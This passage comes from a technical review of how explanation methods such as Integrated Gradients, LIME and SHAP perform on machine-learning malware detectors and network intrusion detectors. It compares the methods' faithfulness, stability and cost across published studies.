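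Bhusal and colleagues retrained a PDF network on the same 135 measurements and found a similar lack of agreement. They report that gradient-based methods ranked features alike, while LIME, SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time ranked them very differently. In their published top-ten lists, however, Integrated Gradients shared six features with SHAP but only one with plain gradients. Its list contained no JavaScript features, although the lists from plain gradients and LIME did. JavaScript had been prominent when Warnecke and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same collection. The two studies may have encoded the measurements differently, which would change both the network and the distance from the baseline.

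Researchers still use deep networks on Drebin's features. *TIF* (2025) trains one called DeepDrebin only on apps from 2014 and tests it on apps from 2015 to June 2025. Warnecke and colleagues' explanations of their Android network are based on the original Drebin collection, whose newest apps date from 2012. The prominence of SEND_SMS in those explanations reflects what the network learned about malware of that period, and a network trained on newer apps may well rely on other features.

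## Networks that read raw code and bytes

When a network reads a program's bytes directly, its input features are positions in the file rather than measurements someone chose. An attribution scores individual bytes or instructions, so the analyst can easily find a feature in the file but has more difficulty interpreting it. A permission's name describes what it allows, but a byte with the value 232 may be an instruction to call a function or part of an icon, and the analyst has to parse or disassemble the file to find out which.

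Byte values are also labels rather than quantities, so the difference between 231 and 232 has no numerical meaning. Networks therefore usually start by replacing each byte with an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. Internal explainers such as Integrated Gradients assign a score to each number in the embedding, and researchers add or average these scores to get one per byte.

### From instructions to a routine

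Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt several networks, including DAMD, which reads an Android app's bytecode, the instructions that the phone executes. They trained and tested DAMD on 2,123 apps, the largest of which had about 520,000 instructions. It detected 92.4% of the malicious apps in the test set.

Query-based explainers worked poorly on inputs of this size. Two runs of LIME on the same app shared, on average, only two of their top 50 instructions. LIME estimated up to half a million coefficients from 500 altered copies, so chance largely determined the list. Integrated Gradients and LRP were repeatable, and their lists were short enough to read. For one app from the GoldDream family, only 14 instructions each had more than a fifth of the highest relevance under LRP, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA.

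The highlighted instructions were in onReceive, a method GoldDream uses to intercept incoming text messages and calls. GoldDream stores the information in files that it later sends to a server. In two other families, the highlighted code took control of the phone or installed the malware permanently. Drebin's linear model had identified GoldDream by the server's address, whereas the bytecode network's explanation pointed to the routine that collects the data.

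Warnecke and colleagues recognised the routine's purpose from the code around the highlighted instructions. The highlighted instructions are generic ones that call a function, load a piece of text or get the length of an array, and the list does not include which function or which text. Within each family, the highlighted sequence was the same in every app, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise code that the family's developers copied from app to app. Such code is good evidence that an app belongs to a known family, but it gives little reason to expect that the network would detect new malware that intercepts messages with differently written code.

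### Brackets, semicolons and missing numbers

Another of the rebuilt networks, VulDeePecker, searches C and C++ source code for vulnerabilities. Warnecke and colleagues tested it on buffer errors, such as writing more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The network reads a snippet of code as a sequence of tokens, which are names, numbers and punctuation marks. Before training, a program replaces variable names and numbers with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT0 and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens.

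One vulnerable snippet reserves space for 50 characters and later copies 100 into it. LIME highlighted memmove, the call that does the copying, and marked wmemset, a call that fills the source text, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated Gradients highlighted wmemset instead. Most programmers would find LIME's explanation more plausible because memmove causes the overflow, but that doesn't show that it is faithful to the network. The two explainers did about equally well in the removal test on this network.

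Neither explanation can show the error, because the network's input doesn't contain it. The cut removed most of the statement that reserves the memory, and the numbers 50 and 100 both became INT0. The code would be safe if it reserved space for 200 characters, but the network would receive the same 50 tokens. The placeholders also change meaning between statements, so VAR0 is the destination in one line and the source in another.

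Warnecke and colleagues noticed that explanations often highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs, and suspected that the network had overfitted, memorising quirks of its training examples. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* followed up by applying LRP to the whole training set and counting how often each token was among a snippet's ten most relevant tokens. INT1 was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets, and the opening bracket for 61.1%.

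The bracket count is weak evidence, because brackets are common. If a snippet of 50 tokens contains four opening brackets, ten tokens chosen at random will include at least one of them 60% of the time. The same paper reports that some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets. But the network cannot have learned these sizes directly, since the placeholders hide them.

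The researchers also trained a linear support vector machine on the same dataset, using only the groups of three consecutive tokens that occur in each snippet. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. The linear model ignores how the groups are arranged, so the labels in this dataset can be predicted without following the logic of the code. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports a similar result for vulnerability detection more broadly, where a simple classifier scored high using only word counts. Here, the deep network gives an analyst no benefit over the linear model, whose exact weights the analyst can read directly.

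### What MalConv looks at

The best-known network for raw Windows programs is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed to read up to the first 2 MB of a file. It divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and passes each window through 128 filters, which are learned patterns. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response:

$$m_c = \max_t\ (a_c \cdot z_t)\,\sigma(b_c \cdot z_t)$$

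$z_t$ is the embedding of window $t$, $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the learned weights of filter $c$, and $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, so that the second factor can reduce the first. The final layers compute the score from the 128 maxima. A pattern counts wherever it occurs, which suits programs because their parts can appear in almost any order.

At most 128 windows determine the maxima, which narrows the explanation to at most 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a 2 MB file. Raff and colleagues located these windows in 224 files. A Windows program begins with headers that describe its layout, followed by sections for code, data and resources such as icons. Between 58% and 61% of the windows were in the main header, and only 13% to 15% were in the two standard code sections. They considered this an improvement because an earlier model based on short byte sequences had relied almost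 entirely on the header.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) were more critical in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*. They applied Integrated Gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a file. For the baseline, they considered a file of zero bytes and an empty file, which consists only of MalConv's padding symbol. They chose the empty file because MalConv gave the zero-filled file a 20% chance of being malware, while the empty file produced no such response.

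In the malicious program that Demetrio and colleagues present, the code section had a large influence on MalConv's score, but the COFF header and the optional header, which hold technical details about the file, had more. Some bytes of the DOS header also raised or lowered the score. This header is left over from the operating system that preceded Windows, and Windows uses only the letters MZ at its start and a pointer to the real header. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned correlations unrelated to malicious behaviour.

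The weight on the COFF and optional headers does not prove this, because Anderson and Roth chose many of the same fields as hand-made features for EMBER, including the linker version and code size. The weight on the DOS header is harder to justify, but the baseline may explain part of it. Most of the DOS header's bytes are the same in every Windows program but absent from the empty baseline, as with the PDF feature pos_page_avg. However, a further experiment by Demetrio and colleagues, which needed no baseline, confirmed that MalConv's score is sensitive to the DOS header.

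### A deeper network and a readable explanation

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different network. It has five convolutional layers and reads the first 100 KB of a file, and they trained versions of it on 7.3 million and 15.6 million programs. They used GradientSHAP, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines, here drawn from 4,000 real programs. They merged neighbouring bytes that pushed the network's decision in the same direction into segments, then identified each segment with a parser and a disassembler.

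For WannaCry, a ransomware worm, the parser turned a list of byte positions into an explanation that resembles a list of hand-made features. The evidence for "malicious" included a checksum field set to zero, a missing digital signature and the names of several imported functions. Malware often has incorrect checksums, although a zero checksum is not malicious in itself.

Coull and Gardner contrast these findings with those on MalConv and attribute the difference to the depth of their network and the amount of training data. However, they did not test networks of different depths, and their baseline of real programs could by itself have removed credit from bytes that all programs share. The two studies also agree more than this contrast suggests, since both networks relied heavily on the file's structure. Some filters in the first layer of the deeper network responded to sequences of instructions,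 but such sequences were not among the features that mattered most to the final score.

One feature the network used was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker adds to the programs it builds. The network treated its presence as evidence that a program was benign, which works because a fair amount of malware is built with other tools. But the header reflects how a program was built rather than what it does, so this feature could become unreliable as soon as the mix of tools changes.

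### Accuracy against boosted trees

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested how well detectors perform after such a change. The study compared MalConv with boosted trees on EMBER features, using 184,103 Windows programs, and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. Canale then excluded a whole group of benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler from the training data and tested the detectors on that group.

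| Detector | AUC, familiar build tools | AUC, unseen build tools |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv (raw bytes) | 0.999993 | 0.958 |
| Boosted trees (EMBER features) | 0.99999 | 0.9996 |

MalConv had an AUC of 0.958, but it gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs a score above 0.999. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught none of the malware, while the boosted trees caught 99.2%. MalConv2, a successor that reads whole files, did no better, with an AUC of 0.947, so the parts of long files that MalConv doesn't read were not the cause of its poor results.

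Like Anderson and Roth's earlier comparison, this one changes the model and its input together. Both detectors could probably have used the shortcut, since the EMBER features include the linker version, but the trees evidently depended on it less. The task was so easy on familiar programs that a histogram of byte values alone was enough to reach an AUC of 0.990. A near-perfect score on such data is therefore poor evidence that a raw-byte network has learned anything about malicious behaviour.

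Joyce and colleagues tested only boosted trees on EMBER2024, the newest large public benchmark, so their results don't show how raw-byte networks compare. They cannot release the program files, so researchers who want to train a raw-byte network have to download them from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products.

Joyce and colleagues' results show that decision trees trained on hand-made features leave plenty of room for improvement. Their dataset, EMBER2024, includes a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. When they mixed these with the benign test files, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of the fall occurs because malware is much rarer in this mixture, which lowers precision even if the detector is just as good. Nobody has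 published a raw-byte result on the same set, so it is unknown whether a network would detect the files that the trees miss.

Newer raw-byte networks have outperformed earlier ones. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) adapted a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, to read the first 50,000 bytes of a program. The model classified 98.35% of test files correctly, compared with 95.71% for MalConv. The study did not compare it with boosted trees.

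The transformer raised far more false alarms on files whose bytes look almost random. It flagged 14% of the benign files in this group, compared with 1.9% of benign files overall, though it missed only 0.08% of the group's malicious files. Compression and encryption make bytes look random, and malware authors use both to hide code, but so do makers of ordinary software. Attributing a decision about such a file to individual bytes would be nearly useless to an analyst, because the bytes have no readable meaning until the program unpacks itself.

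### What hand-made features leave out

One argument for raw input is that an attribution can only identify features the model receives. Suppose two programs import the same functions for reading, encrypting and deleting files. One is ransomware that encrypts a person's documents and deletes the originals, and the other is a backup tool that encrypts a backup and deletes its own temporary copy. A detector that receives only the list of imports must give both programs the same score and the same exact Shapley value for "imports an encryption function". The attribution is perfectly faithful to the detector, but it cannot show what distinguishes the programs because that difference is in code the features do not describe.

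Hand-designed features can also be harder to interpret than an instruction. For Android apps, the EMBER2024 detector uses only general measurements, 696 in all, such as file size, counts of text patterns and the frequency of each byte value. It reached an AUC of 0.987 without using permissions or function calls. If a byte count ranks highest in an explanation, the analyst can't tell where in the app to look, whereas DAMD's explanations of GoldDream at least led to a routine.

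There is some evidence that networks find useful patterns that experts have missed. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by the antivirus company Avast, whose raw-byte network was nearly as accurate as its production features. Combining the network with those features improved accuracy by 4%, so the network must have contributed information that the features lacked.

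With raw input, experts also don't have to design new features as malware changes. The evidence is mixed on how well the learned patterns transfer to other operating systems. Raff and colleagues mention earlier work in which MalConv, trained only on Windows programs, also detected malware for macOS and Linux. In Canale's test on Linux programs, a MalConv trained on Windows files reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.997 for one trained on Linux files.

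In practice, raw-input networks discard information too, usually by cutting off the end of the input. MalConv reads at most 2 MB, Coull and Gardner's network 100 KB, and VulDeePecker 50 tokens. Raff and colleagues removed MalConv's limit in 2020. Only the windows with the strongest responses affect training, so their program scans the file in pieces to find those windows and runs the full calculation on them alone. This cut training memory by a factor of 116.

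They used the savings to let distant parts of a file interact in MalConv2. Encryption, for instance, is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the file system, but the original MalConv examines each window separately before it takes the maxima. MalConv2 computes a summary $g$ of the whole file and uses it to scale what the network finds at each position $t$:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t\,\sigma\bigl(x_t^{\top}\tanh(W^{\top}g)\bigr)$$

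Here $x_t$ is the list of filter responses at that position and $W$ is a table of learned weights. The change makes the network more expressive but its decisions harder to trace. A byte can now affect the score by changing how much a distant piece of code contributes to it, and a list with one number per byte does not show which bytes affected the score in combination.

A recent alternative is to keep the code but explain it in larger units. *AsmRAG* (2026) compares each function in a program with functions from a reference collection and scores how malicious it appears. The program's score is the share of its functions that exceed a threshold, so a program with 200 functions, 10 of them above the threshold, scores 0.05. An analyst can read those 10 functions, which is more practical than inspecting thousands of separate bytes. However, a small malicious part in a large program produces a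 low score, because the harmless functions count in the total.

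## The same explainers on three kinds of intrusion detector

Most intrusion detectors that use machine learning work from summaries of traffic, not the packets themselves. Software such as CICFlowMeter condenses the packets that two machines exchange during a connection into one flow record. According to *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026), a record usually contains the duration, the numbers of packets and bytes, and the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the packet sizes. It also includes counts of flags, the markers that the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts on packets. A SYN flag, for example, marks a request to open a connection. The simpler User Datagram Protocol (UDP) has no flags.

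As with Drebin's features, researchers can give the same records to a deep network, a random forest and boosted trees, then compare the explanations.

### Traffic that cannot exist

The fields of a flow record constrain each other. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, sort the constraints into four kinds:

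- Domain rules: durations and counts cannot be negative, and a flow has exactly one protocol.
- Order rules: the largest packet is at least as large as the mean, and the mean at least as large as the smallest.
- Gate rules: if the protocol is not TCP, all TCP flags are zero.
- Derived-field rules: the range of packet sizes equals the maximum minus the minimum.

Explainers usually ignore these rules. Suppose an analyst uses KernelSHAP to explain the score of a short UDP flow. KernelSHAP keeps some fields of the flow, here the protocol and the smallest packet size, and takes the others from a baseline record.

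| Field | Flow to explain | Baseline record | Mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | UDP | TCP | UDP |
| Packets | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| SYN flags | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest packet (bytes) | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Mean packet (bytes) | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| Largest packet (bytes) | 130 | 80 | 80 |
| Range (bytes) | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The mixed record is a UDP flow with two SYN flags. Its minimum packet size is larger than its mean packet size, and its packet size range is 40 although the largest and smallest packets differ by 10. No traffic could produce this record, but the detector returns a score for it, and KernelSHAP uses that score in the explanation. LIME produces similar records because it adds random noise to each numerical field separately.

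Training does nothing to make the scores of impossible records sensible, so two detectors can agree on all real traffic and disagree there. Let $t$ be 1 if a flow uses TCP and $s$ be 1 if it contains a SYN flag, and compare two small detectors:

| $t$ | $s$ | Possible? | $f = t \times s$ | $g = s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

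No test on real traffic can distinguish $f$ from $g$, but their Shapley values differ, only because of the record in the last row. For a TCP flow with a SYN flag, and a baseline with neither, each feature gets 0.5 in $f$, while in $g$ the SYN flag gets 1 and the protocol gets 0.

An explainer could repair that record by setting the SYN flag to 0 before scoring it. Both detectors would then receive the same explanation, 0.5 for each feature. The drawback is that the explanation of $g$ would give half the credit to a feature that $g$ does not use. A rule-respecting explanation describes how the score varies over possible traffic, not how the detector computes it. An analyst investigating an alert will usually want to know about possible traffic, while a developer checking the detector's formula may prefer the unrepaired version. The choice between conditional and interventional SHAP is much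 the same.

### The valid-query theorem

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove a general version of this point. A record is valid if it obeys all the declared rules. If two detectors return the same result for every query about a valid record, and an explainer applied to one of them queries only valid records, then it produces the same explanation for both, provided it uses the same random draws.

The proof is by induction on the explainer's queries. The first query depends only on the flow and the random draws, so it is the same for both detectors. It concerns a valid record, so the replies are the same too. Each later query can depend only on the flow, the random draws and the earlier replies, so it and its reply are also the same for both detectors. When the explainer stops, it has received the same information about both detectors and must compute the same result.

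A limited converse also holds. If the reply to even one invalid query can affect the explanation, changing that reply alone can change the explanation, even though all replies about valid records stay the same. Whether two real classifiers differ in just this way depends on the kind of model. The detectors $f$ and $g$ differ in this way.

For internal explainers, a detector's "reply" includes more than its score. Integrated Gradients needs the score's slope with respect to each feature. Two detectors can give every UDP flow the same score but have different slopes for the SYN count, because that count is always zero in UDP traffic and the scores of valid flows do not determine what would happen if it rose slightly. Even when Integrated Gradients is restricted to valid records, two detectors with the same scores are guaranteed the same explanations only if their slopes also match.

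The theorem guarantees consistency but not faithfulness, and its guarantee is weak for an explainer that occasionally breaks the rules. For such an explainer, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the smaller of the two detectors' probabilities of receiving at least one invalid query. If 1% of LIME's altered copies broke a rule, a run with 500 copies would include an invalid one more than 99% of the time, and this limit would be almost meaningless. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the explainers in their experiments broke the rules.

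### Four explainers with and without the rules

For the experiments, they built a rule-respecting version of four explainers. One of these, DeepLIFT, is an internal explainer for networks. It compares each unit's output with its output for a baseline and passes the differences back to the features, much as LRP passes back relevance. The changes were as follows:

| Explainer | Standard version | Rule-respecting version |
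|---|---|---|
| LIME | Adds random noise around the flow | Draws a protocol, draws yes/no and categorical fields from training records with that protocol, adds noise to the other fields, then repairs the copy |
| SHAP | Usual baseline records | Benign baseline records; KernelSHAP also repairs every mixed record |
| Integrated Gradients | All-zero baseline and a straight path | Baseline is a training record near the decision threshold; categorical fields switch in whole steps |
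| DeepLIFT | All-zero baseline | Baseline is a training record near the decision threshold |

Only LIME and KernelSHAP repair the records they generate. TreeSHAP receives a different baseline but can still evaluate impossible combinations, so the theorem does not cover it.

Repaired records can be impossible too. Setting the SYN flags to 0, raising the mean packet size to 70 and changing the range to 10 makes the mixed record from the UDP example obey every rule listed above. But its ten packets have a minimum and a mean of 70 bytes, so all of them must be 70 bytes long, and the largest cannot be 80. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that a record can obey the rules without corresponding to real packets, and they tested only whether records obey the rules.

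The study used four public labelled traffic datasets, NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and trained a fully connected deep network, a random forest and XGBoost on each. It applied LIME and SHAP to all three kinds of detector, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to the deep network. The table shows the results for LIME. Repeatability is the Jaccard overlap between the lists of top features from repeated runs, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

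| Detector | Dataset | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, with rules | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | NSL-KDD | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Network | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Network | UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Forest | NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
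| Forest | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Forest | UNSW-NB15 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Forest | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | NSL-KDD | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| XGBoost | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | UNSW-NB15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In six settings, standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, while the rule-respecting version averaged 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, which shows that perfect repeatability can depend on how LIME generates its copies. In the other six settings, the rule-respecting version was always more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against standard LIME's 0.31. Only standard LIME's repeatability therefore differed much between the two groups.

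A score of exactly 1.00 is strange for a method that relies on random copies, especially for three different detectors on the same two datasets. A few dominant features could produce it, but so could using the same random seed for every run, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report their seeds.

*An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* shows that LIME explanations can be highly repeatable but have limited faithfulness to the detector. On hospital networks, the top three features had an average overlap of 0.972 across repeated LIME runs. But LIME's linear model fitted the detector poorly, explaining about a third of the variation in its scores. The ranking still had some value, since replacing the top feature lowered the score by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.09 for a random feature.

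### Faithfulness on networks and on trees

To measure faithfulness, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced highly ranked features with their average values and recorded how far the score fell. They then correlated the size of each attribution with the drop in score. A positive correlation means that features with larger attributions tended to matter more to the score, and a negative correlation means the opposite.

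Switching to the rule-respecting version of LIME changed the sign of this correlation in all four network cases but in only one of the eight tree cases. Counting signs is crude, because a move from −0.05 to 0.20 counts and a fall from 0.66 to 0.56 does not. But the average size of the change was also larger for the network, at 0.48, than for the forest (0.17) or XGBoost (0.21). LIME's explanations of a network seem to depend more on which artificial records it uses than its explanations of tree models do.

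One plausible reason is that the models handle unusual values differently. A forest sends even a very unusual record to existing leaves and averages outputs learned from training data. A network's weighted sums can keep growing as a record becomes less like real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They report a statistic for interactions between features, but do not specify how they averaged or scaled it, so comparing the network with the forest may not be meaningful. The statistic was higher for the network on all four datasets, and strong interactions would make a network harder to describe with LIME's linear model. On UNSW-NB15, however, the values were almost equal, at 1.50 for the network and 1.47 for the forest, yet LIME's faithfulness changed sign for the network but not for the forest.

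SHAP was less sensitive to the change of version. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Detector | Explainer | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Network | DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Network | LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Forest | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Forest | LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 |
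| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 |

By this measure, both SHAP and LIME gave their most faithful explanations for the forest. Standard SHAP and LIME both did slightly worse on XGBoost, which also uses trees, than on the network, so using trees does not by itself explain the forest's advantage.

These results do not show whether obeying the rules makes explanations better or worse. The rule-respecting version of LIME both changes the sampling and repairs the copies, and no experiment tests the two changes separately. It also draws a new protocol for each copy, so an explanation of a UDP flow may be based largely on TCP flows. Like the explainers, the faithfulness test can break the rules, because it replaces one field with its average. A flow's smallest packet may then be larger than its mean packet size. The test may therefore favour explanations based on impossible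 records, and LIME's negative values for the network may be partly due to this.

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applied LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to a recurrent network that prioritises alerts. It found DeepLIFT the most faithful, with an average correlation of 0.76, whereas SHAP came first on El-Mahmoud and colleagues' network.

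### How far the explanations agree

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared every pair of 12 combinations of detector and explainer, or 66 pairs per dataset. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average overlap between the top five features was between 0.17 and 0.32.

Differences between the detectors may explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it, because LIME and SHAP rankings for the same network had a correlation of −0.14 on NSL-KDD.

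The rule-respecting explanations agreed with each other somewhat more than the standard ones did, with an average correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.22. Part of the increase may arise because the new versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the same baseline on the same network. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but because they share a baseline, neither independently confirms the other.

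The baseline also mattered when the researchers attacked the network with small changes to the features and then repaired the altered records. They compared the explanations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions in the same proportions. Averaged over attack strengths, replacing the all-zero baseline with a real training record raised the similarity from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for Integrated Gradients. The rule-respecting versions of SHAP and LIME did slightly worse than the standard ones, with similarity falling from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP and from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME.

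Agreement with expert knowledge was no more consistent. For each attack type in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the researchers defined a set of six to eight relevant features and checked how many appeared among an explanation's top 15. The highest shares were 63%, for the forest on attacks that guess passwords over SSH, a remote login protocol, and 59%, for the network on botnet traffic. Rule-respecting LIME on the network found only 6.4% of the relevant features on average. Records of this type have about 80 features, so 15 chosen at random would include about 19% of the relevant ones on average.

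*Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) makes a similar comparison, applying SHAP to a random forest and two deep networks trained on CIC-IDS-2017. Its expert features come partly from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Like Arp and colleagues' comparison with known malware families, this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What an explanation costs

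Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, measured how much computation explanations required and how stable they were for traffic from internet-connected household and industrial devices. The dataset, CICIoT2023, covers 105 devices and 33 types of attack, with 39 features per record. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed these, along with identical records with conflicting labels, so that no test record also appeared in the training data.

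The study compared logistic regression, which is a linear model, with a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees and XGBoost with 300 trees. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, the results were:

| Detector | F1 score | False alarm rate | Seconds to explain 5,000 flows with TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 30.8% | – |
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 1.0% | 5.6 |
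| Random forest | 0.983 | 0.2% | 700.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Logistic regression would provide exact explanations, but it flagged almost a third of the harmless flows. The decision tree is a more serious alternative because it nearly matched the larger models and an analyst can trace each classification through at most 20 tests. However, its false alarm rate was about four times the forest's.

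Explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost. At these speeds, explaining all 3.1 million flows in the test set would take about 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. The forest's trees were up to 20 levels deep, compared with 8 for XGBoost. The number and depth of the trees account for a factor of about three, according to the formula for TreeSHAP's computing time. The rest must come from the number of leaves and the software. The software probably matters a lot, since a single decision tree also took longer to explain than 300 boosted trees.

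Which model is faster to explain can depend on the version of SHAP. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the standard version took 13.9 milliseconds per flow for the forest and 0.1 for XGBoost, but the rule-respecting version took 249 for the forest and 1,991 for XGBoost. A larger set of baseline records may be the reason, since it slows interventional TreeSHAP.

To save time, a system could explain only the flows it flags as attacks. On the balanced test set, this would roughly halve the work but leave missed attacks unexplained. Tolay also tried explaining unflagged flows whose attack score exceeded a low threshold. When the threshold was low enough to cover about 95% of the missed attacks, this saved only 15% to 23% of the work. In the original mix of traffic, where about 95% of the flows were attacks, it saved less than 3%.

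### Stability under small changes

Tolay measured stability on 100 flows, half of them malicious, by making small changes to nine continuous features such as packet rate and average packet size. The typical change was 1% of the feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay counted a changed flow only if the detector's classification stayed the same and the attack probability it assigned changed by no more than 0.05.

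| Detector | Overlap of top five features | Correlation of full rankings | Change in attributions, benign flows | Change in attributions, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The overlap is again a Jaccard score, so replacing one of five features lowers it to 0.67. The median was 0.67 for XGBoost and 1 for the decision tree and the forest. The forest's explanations were the most stable but took by far the most computation. For all three detectors, the attributions changed more for attacks than for benign flows, which is unfortunate because analysts mostly read explanations of alerts. TreeSHAP is deterministic, so all these changes come from the detectors' response to slightly different inputs.

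The test has the same weakness as LIME. It changes the minimum, mean and maximum packet size separately, so if all the packets in a flow are the same size, the changed flow can have a minimum above its mean. Tolay notes that the changes do not produce realistic traffic.

The study also shows that a model may perform almost as well without a feature ranked as important. XGBoost's built-in importance measure put most of the weight on a feature called Number, whose median was 10 in benign flows and 100 in attacks. After Tolay removed it and retrained the model, the F1 score on the full test set fell by only 0.00002, so other features carried nearly the same information. The importance rankings for the original and retrained models could each be correct without showing that any feature is necessary for detecting attacks.

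Tolay did not test a deep network, and existing stability figures for networks come from different tests. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* reports that a neural detector's top ten SHAP features overlapped by averages of 0.87 and 0.81 across five runs with different random seeds. Bouke and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 for tree ensembles trained on different parts of the data. Overlaps and rank correlations are not comparable, so these figures do not show which kind of detector has more stable explanations.

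### Forests and networks on the same device traffic

Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, come closer to a direct comparison. They applied LIME and KernelSHAP to a random forest and three deep networks (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent) on three datasets of device traffic. They measured sparsity, which is higher when an explanation concentrates on fewer features.

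| Detector | BoT-IoT, SHAP | BoT-IoT, LIME | N-BaIoT, SHAP | N-BaIoT, LIME | Edge-IIoT, SHAP | Edge-IIoT, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Fully connected network | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Convolutional network | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Recurrent network | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

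With SHAP, the forest had the least concentrated explanations on two datasets and the most concentrated on BoT-IoT. With LIME, it had the most concentrated on N-BaIoT. The kind of model therefore does not determine how few features an analyst has to review. The measure of concentration is also questionable if the attributions kept their signs, because it rescales the values in each explanation to run from 0 to 1. This can place features with no effect near the middle and make a short explanation look diffuse.

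Munilla and Khammas then altered flows just enough to change the verdict and compared the top ten features before and after. This attack needs gradients, so they could not run it on the forest. They do not report the overlaps separately for each network. On BoT-IoT, SHAP kept 45% of its top ten features, less than the 53% that two random lists of ten would share on average, because the dataset has only 19 features. LIME kept 85%, but in a separate test it ranked a deliberately irrelevant feature first. A change in the explanation may also be correct here, because the verdict has changed.

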